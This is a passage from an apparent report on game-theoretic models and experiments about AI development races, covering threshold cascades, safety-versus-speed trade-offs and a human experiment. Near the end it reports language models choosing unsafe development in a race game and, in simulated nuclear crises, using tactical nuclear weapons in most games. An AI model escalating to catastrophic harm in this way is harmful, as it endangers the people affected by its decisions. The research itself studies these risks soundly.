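The leader may also influence the others more strongly. Suppose the danger again grows with each racer, but every developer gives the leader three times the weight of any other rival. If A leads, its racing alone counts for 3/7, or 43 percent, of what the others respond to. The limit immediately rises to 5.4, and all five developers end up racing even if B's cost is 4.

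F is the most reluctant of the six, and under equal weights its restraint did not change any other developer's decision. If F is the leader, however, the race is much smaller. With B's cost at 3, A and B race, but C sees a weighted share of only 2/7 and holds back. Even if the other five all started out racing, E, D and C would drop out in turn.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in simulations of large networks where a few developers had many more connections than the rest. In a long race, making the best-connected developer always develop safely was usually enough to get the others to do the same, even in a population of about a thousand. But the simulated developers copy more successful neighbors instead of responding to thresholds, and the few companies at the frontier may not form that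 kind of network.

Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, provide a test of whether a group can withstand a shock of a given size, whatever the pattern of weights. They developed it for harmful conduct inside institutions such as banks and police departments, and it applies when nobody who has joined can drop out. For a shock of k members, one adds the k strongest influences on each person to any constant pressure and checks that the total is below that person's threshold. If everyone passes, no k members can start a cascade, because nobody else would join in the first round.

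The six developers fail this test for k = 1 when B's cost is 4. If A's racing is the constant pressure and every rival has equal weight, one more racer raises p to 0.4, which is above the thresholds of both B and C. The group would pass if B and C both had costs above 5.2.

### Steps that cannot be undone

A race is harder to unwind if developers cannot recover what they have spent. With the original costs and equal weights, if each developer cannot recover the 1 it spends on racing once it has joined, the cost of continuing is 2 for B, 4 for C, 5 for D and 7 for E. If A stops, E still drops out, but B, C and D now keep one another racing. An outside observer might conclude that these three had become less worried about a disaster, although only their cost of continuing had changed.

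Stopping can also be irreversible, as in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can resume whenever it likes. A permanent stop would probably raise d, since a developer that was wrong about its rivals could not catch up later, and a higher d means a lower threshold. But a pause may not remove the danger, because in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* capabilities that are already ahead of safety research remain dangerous until safety catches up.

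### Degrees of speed

The jump from one racer to five also depends on the assumption that developers either race or hold back. Suppose instead that each can choose any speed from zero to one, and that p is the average speed of its rivals. A developer moving at speed a gets the fraction a of the benefit 2 + 8p and bears a cost of ca², so full speed costs c as before and the first small steps add little cost. A developer does best at a speed of (2 + 8p)/(2c), or at full speed if that exceeds one. The six developers then settle at these speeds.

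| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's cost is 3 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 65% | 50% | 34% | 71% |
| B's cost is 4 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% | 48% | 33% | 68% |

Raising B's cost now reduces the average speed by about three percentage points. The starting point no longer affects the outcome, and even F develops at a third of full speed. The cost of slow development is low enough that everyone does some of it, so there is no gap for the cascade to cross.

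A free choice of speed does not always have this effect. If costs rose in proportion to speed, each developer would again choose either zero or full speed, unless it was exactly indifferent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let both firms choose any speed and still find that, at intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or hold capability growth to the speed of safety progress. Past conduct could still affect which of these the firms expect of each other.

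### What one would have to measure

To apply a threshold model to real firms, a researcher would need to know what each firm would spend on racing, how much risk it thinks its own racing adds, and what it would lose in a disaster, lose by being left behind, and gain from a lead. The amounts must all be in the same unit, but any unit will do because the threshold is a ratio. Revenue and hardware costs are fairly easy to compare. It is much less clear how a company would weigh either against a catastrophe that might kill its own staff, and its chief executive, board and investors may well disagree.

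The measurements would also have to be very precise. One developer or five could end up racing, depending on whether B thinks its racing adds 2 or 3 percentage points of risk. Few people could say with confidence which number better describes their own view.

A developer's behavior puts only rough limits on its threshold. A developer that races while four of its five rivals do has a threshold of 0.8 or lower, but this is equally true of A, B, C, D and E. The order in which they joined the race would narrow the limits further, if each knew at the time who else was racing. AI companies often can't know this, because their rivals have unreleased internal models. A researcher would therefore need to know what each firm believed about the others, which of them it paid most attention to, and whether it thought the danger came from every racer or only from the leader.

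General measures of risk tolerance may be a poor guide to developers' thresholds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants' answers on a standard test of risk preferences did not significantly predict whether they developed unsafely, but their opponent's last move did. However, the risk was private, so the experiment could not show how people respond to a danger that threatens everyone.

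Researchers also can't simply borrow a distribution of thresholds from another field. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that individuals seem to differ in their thresholds, but that the shape of the distribution depends strongly on the system under study. For AI developers, the most useful evidence would be each firm's account, recorded in advance, of which rivals would have to race before it would, and which would have to stop before it would. Researchers would need both answers because a firm that has already paid for its data centers may keep racing in conditions that would not have led it to start.

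## What happens when one disaster would hit every developer

A common hazard is a risk of disaster that would harm every developer, whoever caused it. In formal models of AI races, a larger common hazard makes a developer more cautious only when that developer can expect its own restraint to reduce the danger, either directly or by leading its rivals to hold back too. Most of these models treat developers as identical, so they cannot produce a cascade from one threshold to the next. But they can show what a developer's threshold depends on and how it changes as the technology becomes more dangerous.

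### Trading safety for speed

The measure of enmity described earlier comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of this kind. As Bova and colleagues restate it, a developer's capability is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. The winner gets 1 and every other developer gets 1 minus the enmity, unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0.

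Suppose enmity is 0.4, the leader's capability is 0.1 higher than the runner-up's, and everyone knows this. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15. Losing to this leader is worth (1 − 0.4) × 0.25 = 0.15, so the runner-up doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

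More developers make a disaster more likely because the top two are then closer in capability on average. If capabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.4, the average risk is 67 percent with two developers and 83 percent with five.

Information can also increase the risk. With the same payoffs, two developers that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Developers that know they are almost level cut their safety almost to zero, and the extra caution of those with a clear lead does not make up for it.

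The developers in this model differ in capability but have the same enmity and lose equally from a disaster. The values are assumed rather than measured. If enmity varied, the runner-up's would matter more than the leader's, because the leader sets its safety according to what the runner-up would do. If the runner-up's enmity were 0.8, the leader in the example could maintain a safety level of only 0.125, however low its own enmity. Each developer also chooses only once, so none can reward a rival's restraint by slowing down.

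### How far two firms carry a dangerous technology

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms that develop a technology at the same speed until they stop for good. Each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and its hazard, or chance per unit of time, depends only on the leader's technology. Only developing the technology is dangerous, not using it, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and the profits continue.

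A firm that develops for a little longer raises all its later profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. Its stopping rule is therefore

stop when the proportional growth in profit from its own progress ≤ the hazard

If another month of development would raise profits by 5 percent and carry a 4 percent chance of disaster, a firm continues. If the chance is 6 percent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. The size of the profits makes no difference, because a firm that earns ten times as much also has ten times as much to lose.

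A firm's profit growth depends on its rival's level of technology, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to bound how far the leader's technology can go. The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival was about to stop there too. This assumption makes the firm too optimistic, because it counts on winning customers from a rival that is advancing just as fast. But no equilibrium goes beyond this bound. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, as the only one still developing, will want to stop as well.

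The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never started, because in the model a rival's progress never reduces the proportional return on a firm's own progress.

In one of the paper's examples, a better product raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30 percent per unit of time. When the firms are level, taking customers from a rival that stood still would add another 50 percent. The hazard starts at 20 percent and grows at a rate of 40 percent. With these values, the floor is about 1.9 units of development time and the ceiling is about 3.5. If the two firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose about 1.0, because neither wins customers from the other when both advance. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms stop at the ceiling,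 more than three times as far as they would choose together.

Both firms start as unconditional builders because, whatever the rival does, profits at first grow faster than the hazard. Beyond the ceiling, the greater danger makes each firm want to stop only if the other stops too. Each firm's threshold then lies between 0 and 1, and the competition becomes a coordination problem.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the ceiling also holds for more than two firms, because each firm that stops can expect the others to follow one by one. That expectation would probably fail if the firms differed. In the example, if one of five firms thought the hazard was half as large as the others did, its ceiling would come about 1.7 units later. The danger depends only on the leader, so the other four would lose profits by stopping earlier without becoming any safer. The most optimistic firm's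 ceiling would then matter more than the average.

The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If it persisted at the level already reached, a firm would compare the growth in its profit with

the rate at which the hazard is rising ÷ (the discount rate + the hazard)

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.06 per unit of time, this comes to 0.2 when the hazard is 0.2, but only 0.1 when the hazard is 0.5. A uniformly higher hazard would therefore prolong the race, because firms already facing a high hazard have less to lose.

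### When a rival learns of a stop too late

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1, so an endless race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If each firm could see the other stop, both would stop at once.

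If both firms stop immediately, the outcome is worth 10 times current profit to each. If both race forever, it is worth 1.18 times current profit, and a firm that stops without its rival ever finding out gets 0.74 times. When news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, racing forever is an equilibrium, and so is stopping together. When the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

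Slow detection is enough because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. But each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may hold out beyond the ceiling. Faster detection reduces what a firm gains by holding out. When detection is fast, halving the average delay roughly halves the paper's upper limit on the firms' expected overshoot.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

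A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm is either rational or an unconditional builder, which never stops, and neither can tell which type the other is. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. With an average delay of two units, the formulas give three zones.

| Trust | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race forever in every equilibrium |
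| About 9% to 17% | Either stop immediately or race forever, since both are equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Can still stop immediately, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

In the high-trust zone, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 percent trust, the limit is 4 percent.

The zones have two boundaries because firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Stopping first takes more trust when the rival learns of it only after a delay, since even a rational rival keeps racing until then.

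The percentages are low because Fudenberg and Koh chose values that make a joint stop very attractive. The percentages also describe only what rational firms are willing to do. If each firm has a 17 percent chance of being rational, both are rational in only 3 percent of pairs. In the other 97 percent, at least one firm keeps going until disaster strikes.

Faster detection does not always help. The next table gives the expected payoff of each course of action, using the same values with trust at 8.3 percent. The first two payoff columns assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed moment, while the third assumes that it stops only when it learns that the other firm has stopped.

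| Average delay | Stop at the agreed moment | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three units, a firm that waits for proof that the other has stopped faces a long period of danger, so it does better to stop at the agreed moment. With a delay of one unit, the proof arrives soon enough to be worth waiting for. But if both firms wait, neither stops, so neither gives the other proof. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so with the shorter delay both firms race forever in every equilibrium.

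With a delay of 0.4, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever. Early stopping becomes possible again, although one firm has to stop first and the other follow. At this low level of trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 75 percent, or about 30 percent if detection is instant. With these values, faster detection eliminates and then restores early stopping only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, a shorter delay moves the firms straight from the middle zone to the high-trust zone.

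All rational firms in this model need the same amount of trust. If they differed, then at 20 percent trust a rational firm that needed 30 percent would behave like the type that never stops. Other firms would have to count it as that type, which would lower their own trust and could push the next most demanding firm into racing. Baliga and Sjöström describe this chain of suspicion, which could start from a few firms that would truly never stop.

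### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two identical firms that can change speed at will. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger unless a firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and the hazard can then grow with that gap. When the firms are level with each other and with safety research, pacing means advancing at the speed of safety research.

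Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the growth in profit that pacing gives up. In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms pace, each gives up growth of (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A firm that paces alone while its rival races gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1. These two numbers are the boundaries in the table. When the hazard rises over time, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would be equally costly to the racing firms.

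| Hazard of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

At a hazard below 0.5, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so the game is Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.5 and 1, it is something close to a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 times current profit and racing together about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it does slightly better by racing too. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

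Faster safety research reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If it moved at 90 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Greater patience also favors pacing when the hazard rises over time, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. But firms whose capabilities are too far ahead of safety research race forever even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to the danger.

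Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm deploys its new models after a fixed lag, and its rival sees only deployed models. The firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the lead it gained, even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and it can be sustained with any lag if the hazard is above 1. Between those values, it can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average wait for a disaster under that hazard. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. Firms that want to pace each other may therefore benefit from letting outsiders verify their internal progress.

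The model takes the speed of safety research as given and assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Real firms might also disagree about which hazard range they are in. If one thought the hazard was 0.4 and the other 0.9, the first would race regardless and the second would race because the first did. Pacing would probably require every firm to believe the hazard was at least in the middle range, so the most important evidence would be whatever could persuade the most optimistic firm.

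### When a worse disaster does not deter anyone

A larger shared danger does not deter developers if each expects its rival to deploy anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two identical players that are close to deploying AGI. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first, and does not consider the option of neither deploying.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, that AGI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other, and that a disaster has a probability of 20 percent and would cost each player 200. These numbers are invented. The expected payoffs are

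- from deploying first: 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18
- from letting the rival deploy: −0.2 × 200 = −40

Each player rushes to deploy first even though it expects to lose 18 by doing so. Its expected loss from a disaster is 40 whether or not it deploys first, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. A player will deploy first whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. Between these values, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy at an expected loss. A worse disaster widens this region. If a disaster cost 400 instead of 200, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5.

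*Racing to Ruin* seems to contradict this conclusion, because a greater hazard makes its firms stop sooner. But those firms can see a rival stop and respond, unlike the two players in the example. If those players could both refrain and get 0, neither would want to deploy and get −18 unless it expected the other to deploy. Nuclear deterrence likewise depends on waiting being safer than striking first. How much a common hazard restrains developers therefore depends less on its size than on whether they expect rivals to reciprocate.

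In this model, giving the players different losses from a disaster would not restore caution, because a player that would lose 1,000 would lose it whoever caused the disaster. Differences in beliefs about safety matter much more. If a player thinks its own AGI would carry a 20 percent risk and its rival's a 30 percent risk, letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The paper calls this added incentive a "saviour premium". A player that thought its rival was safer by the same margin would wait until AGI was worth about 43. Two players can each believe they are the safer one, and the worse they think a disaster would be, the more eager both are to deploy first.

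### How rivals react when one lab holds back

Some rivals respond partly, rather than always following or never following. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research. Research by every lab, not just the leader, adds to the common hazard, and reaching advanced AI earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

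In the main calibration, three identical labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held every lab to the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the importance of arriving early so that labs in the model would choose that share. The calibration therefore cannot show that labs race this fast.

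The 69-month figure does come from the model. It requires labs to cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, and they still make progress because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead, the best common rule would let labs use 0.72 percent of their computing power for research and would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

The model also shows why a lab deciding alone is much less willing to wait. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would wait only for a reduction of about 8.3 points or more. Of these, 0.25 come from its preference for earlier profits, 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

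If one lab holds back slightly from a position in which all are equal, its rivals slow down when

value of the prize ÷ value each surviving lab keeps regardless > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller than N(N − 2), they speed up. One lab's restraint gives each rival a better chance of winning, and this has two opposite effects. A rival whose chance is still below one half gains more probability from each further month of lead, which encourages it to speed up. But it also expects more from surviving, so it has more to lose in a disaster. The second effect is stronger when the prize is large.

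With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so when one lab slows down, the other always does too. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times what each lab keeps anyway, and with five labs, more than 15 times. Restraint by one lab is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more labs. Gan's calibration uses a ratio of exactly 3 for three labs, so a small change in one lab's pace has no effect on the others.

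A large cut by one lab does have some effect. If one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

The two rivals slow down by the same amount because they are identical. Labs with different thresholds would probably respond unevenly. One might cut back sharply and give the next a reason to follow, or none might cut back at all. The prize might also be worth 20 times what a lab with little other business would keep anyway, but less than the rest of a large, diversified company's business. In a field of five, a small step back by one lab could then slow the lab with little other business and speed up the diversified company.

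## What experiments and simulations of AI races have found

Anyone modelling an AI race has to assume how a developer responds when a rival speeds up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one of the few experiments in which people chose how to respond. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing one other participant for technological supremacy.

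In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round. The table gives the row player's points.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it was expected to last nine rounds. The company that had taken the most steps won 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each. A point was worth 2 pence, so the prize was worth £2.

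A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race, while a loser kept its points however it had played. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

### Risk levels and risk preferences

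Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Participants analyzed | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
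| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. People played Unsafe more often in this version, but the difference was only just significant. (A caption in the paper states the opposite, but the averages support this result.) The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in play was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

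To measure risk preferences, the researchers had each participant pick one of six coin-flip gambles before the race. The safest gave 28 points for certain, and the riskiest gave either 2 or 70. The choice did not predict Unsafe play, and a large effect is unlikely. Given the margin of error in one of the main regressions, someone who picked the riskiest gamble might have played Unsafe between 49 and 63 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for someone who picked the safest.

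*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015 between gamble choice and Unsafe play. However, people with different patterns of play tended to choose different gambles, so risk preference may have affected when people played Unsafe, if not how often.

This result is evidence against the idea that general risk tolerance determines a participant's threshold. It would make sense if disliking risk makes people more afraid of both a setback and losing the race. It is weaker evidence about the role of specific beliefs, such as how much danger a developer thinks its own racing adds, because everyone in the experiment was told the exact risk.

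### When only unsafe play is stable, and when safe play is too

The experiment's rules imply a threshold for each level of risk. If players had to commit in advance to playing either Safe or Unsafe throughout, these would be a player's expected points over the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
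| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With no risk, an Unsafe player would expect 121.6 points against a Safe rival and 68 against an Unsafe one. A Safe player would expect 59 and 5.4. Two Safe players have no reason to switch if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − maximum risk), which requires a maximum risk of at least 0.515. Two Unsafe players have no reason to switch if 68 × (1 − maximum risk) ≥ 5.4, which requires a maximum risk of at most 0.921. Below 0.515, only Unsafe play is stable and everyone is an unconditional builder. Between the two cut-offs, both are stable. Above 0.921, only Safe play is stable and everyone is a holdout.

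Both of the original risk levels, 60 and 90 percent, fall in the middle range, but the thresholds they imply are far apart. To maximize average points, a player should play Unsafe if the chance of facing an Unsafe rival is at least 0.32 at 60 percent risk, or at least 0.97 at 90 percent risk. A player who put that chance at 0.5 should therefore have played Unsafe at 60 percent risk but not at 90. In the experiment, people played Unsafe equally often at both levels.

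One reason may be that players could respond to each other during the race. The researchers added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing Safe is never stable, because a rival can play Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and win with little risk.

At 90 percent, the only stable strategy is to play Safe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy plays Unsafe in eight of nine rounds and finishes half a step behind. Because it loses the race, it faces no risk of a setback and keeps 16.6 points. Always playing Unsafe against the same rival would be worth only 6.8 points.

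Pham and colleagues also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. The main version of the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels, but people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make success have very little effect on which strategies players copied and make random switching more common. With that much randomness, the model does little to explain why people played as they did.

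### The opponent's last move and position in the race

In the main regressions, the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of what people did next. In one regression covering 2,888 decisions, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played it. At those odds, someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would play it about 70 percent of the time.

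The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. When a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 90 percent in the most detailed regression without first-round choices. In the pre-registered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may come from pairs that settled into Unsafe play early.

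The evidence on position is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression omits players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Adding the regression's coefficients gives the effect of position after other moves.

| Last round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe per step of lead |
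|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play only among people who had just played Safe. Among those who had just played Unsafe, leaders were more likely to play Unsafe again, possibly because people inclined to play Unsafe both get ahead and keep playing it. The researchers planned neither analysis in advance and warn that the results show associations rather than causes.

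There is still good reason to think thresholds depend on position, because the rules of this race make them do so even for a player whose attitude to risk never changes. In an invented example, both players know that round nine is the last and that the maximum risk is 60 percent. One player has earned 12 points and played Unsafe in four of the first eight rounds. If it wants the most points on average, its threshold depends on its position.

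| Position before the last round | Threshold for playing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| A full step ahead | None: a holdout |
| Half a step ahead | 0.18 |
| Level | None: an unconditional builder |
| Behind | None: an unconditional builder |

A player who is a full step ahead wins anyway, so playing Unsafe only adds risk. If the lead is half a step, playing Safe could let the rival tie. A player who is level can win, or at least avoid losing, by playing Unsafe. A player who is behind might still tie, and faces no setback if it loses.

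If thresholds work like this among AI developers, a rival's buildup increases the share of rivals that are building and leaves those that held back further behind, which lowers their thresholds. In the earlier example with six developers, B, with a cost of 4, held back while only A raced. If A's growing lead raised B's loss from being left behind from 10 to 12, B's threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.2 and it would join. A cascade that seemed to have ended could therefore restart without another developer starting to build first. A comfortable lead might also make the leader more willing to slow down.

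The experiment probably exaggerates the incentive to catch up, because a losing player faces no penalty for its Unsafe choices, whereas an AI company in second place can still cause a disaster by cutting corners. Each player's risk also affected only that player, so the results may not apply to a hazard that everyone shares, although people tended to copy their opponent's last move, which suggests that some would reciprocate a rival's restraint.

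Playing in pairs also hides most differences between thresholds. With one rival, the share of rivals that just played Unsafe is either 0 or 1, so people with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would both copy their rival's last move. Researchers would need larger groups to tell them apart. The participants also had two minutes per decision and a bonus of at most £5 at stake, whereas a company has months, a board and investors, and may have billions of dollars at stake.

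### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both of the original researchers, had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-player race. Each model played against a copy of itself in 30 races, ten at each risk level. The table compares the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
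| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People varied much more in their play than most individual models did. Grouping similar sequences of play produced eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. GPT-5-nano's play fell into three of them 95 percent of the time, and all of Claude Opus 5's play fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its sequences matched none of the common patterns. Each model played against a copy of itself, which probably reduced its variety, while people faced opponents unlike themselves.

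Claude Opus 5 behaved most like a player with a fixed cut-off for risk. It almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk level.

Pham and colleagues told some of the models that their company's executive was very cautious, very willing to take risks, or somewhere in between. Changing the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This shows that the models follow instructions about risk, but not that they have risk preferences like those the researchers measured in people.

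The races with three, four and five companies come closer to the conditions for a cascade, but only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played them. In 180 races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding a rival, because the payoffs also changed. When every company plays Safe, each earns 1 point per round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race.

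With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. This fits the idea that falling behind lowers the threshold. But when the instructions favored risk, leaders played Unsafe more often than trailing companies. Pham and colleagues suspect that these companies were leading because they had already played Unsafe more often.

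It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race. Its play also changed when the researchers told a different story about the same game.

### Races on unequal networks

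The experiments gave everyone the same number of rivals, but Cimpeanu and colleagues varied who competes with whom in the network simulations mentioned earlier, first posted in 2020. Each developer always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe until it copies a more successful neighbor.

Consider a short race in which Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones and the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If everyone competes with everyone else, developers are better off all playing Safe once the risk of disaster passes 33 percent. But Unsafe play tends to spread until the risk reaches 78 percent, so between these values developers tend to race even though it leaves them all worse off.

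Arranging developers on a grid, where each has four neighbors, made almost no difference to Unsafe play. Unsafe play fell substantially in scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. It fell furthest when a developer's neighbors were likely to be connected to each other. But in long races where earnings along the way matter more, these networks sometimes increased Unsafe play even where Safe play would have been better for everyone.

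The reduction depends on the assumption that a developer with more connections takes part in more races and adds up its earnings from all of them, which makes its neighbors more likely to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of connections, the results returned to roughly those of the grid. The assumption may not hold for AI companies, because a company with more competitors may have to share the same customers with more rivals.

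### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have also differed in how readily they escalate in simulations of other conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used at least tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike |
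|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne attributes the difference to the prospect of losing when time ran out. If so, this is another case of a player's threshold falling as its position worsens. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may have contributed.

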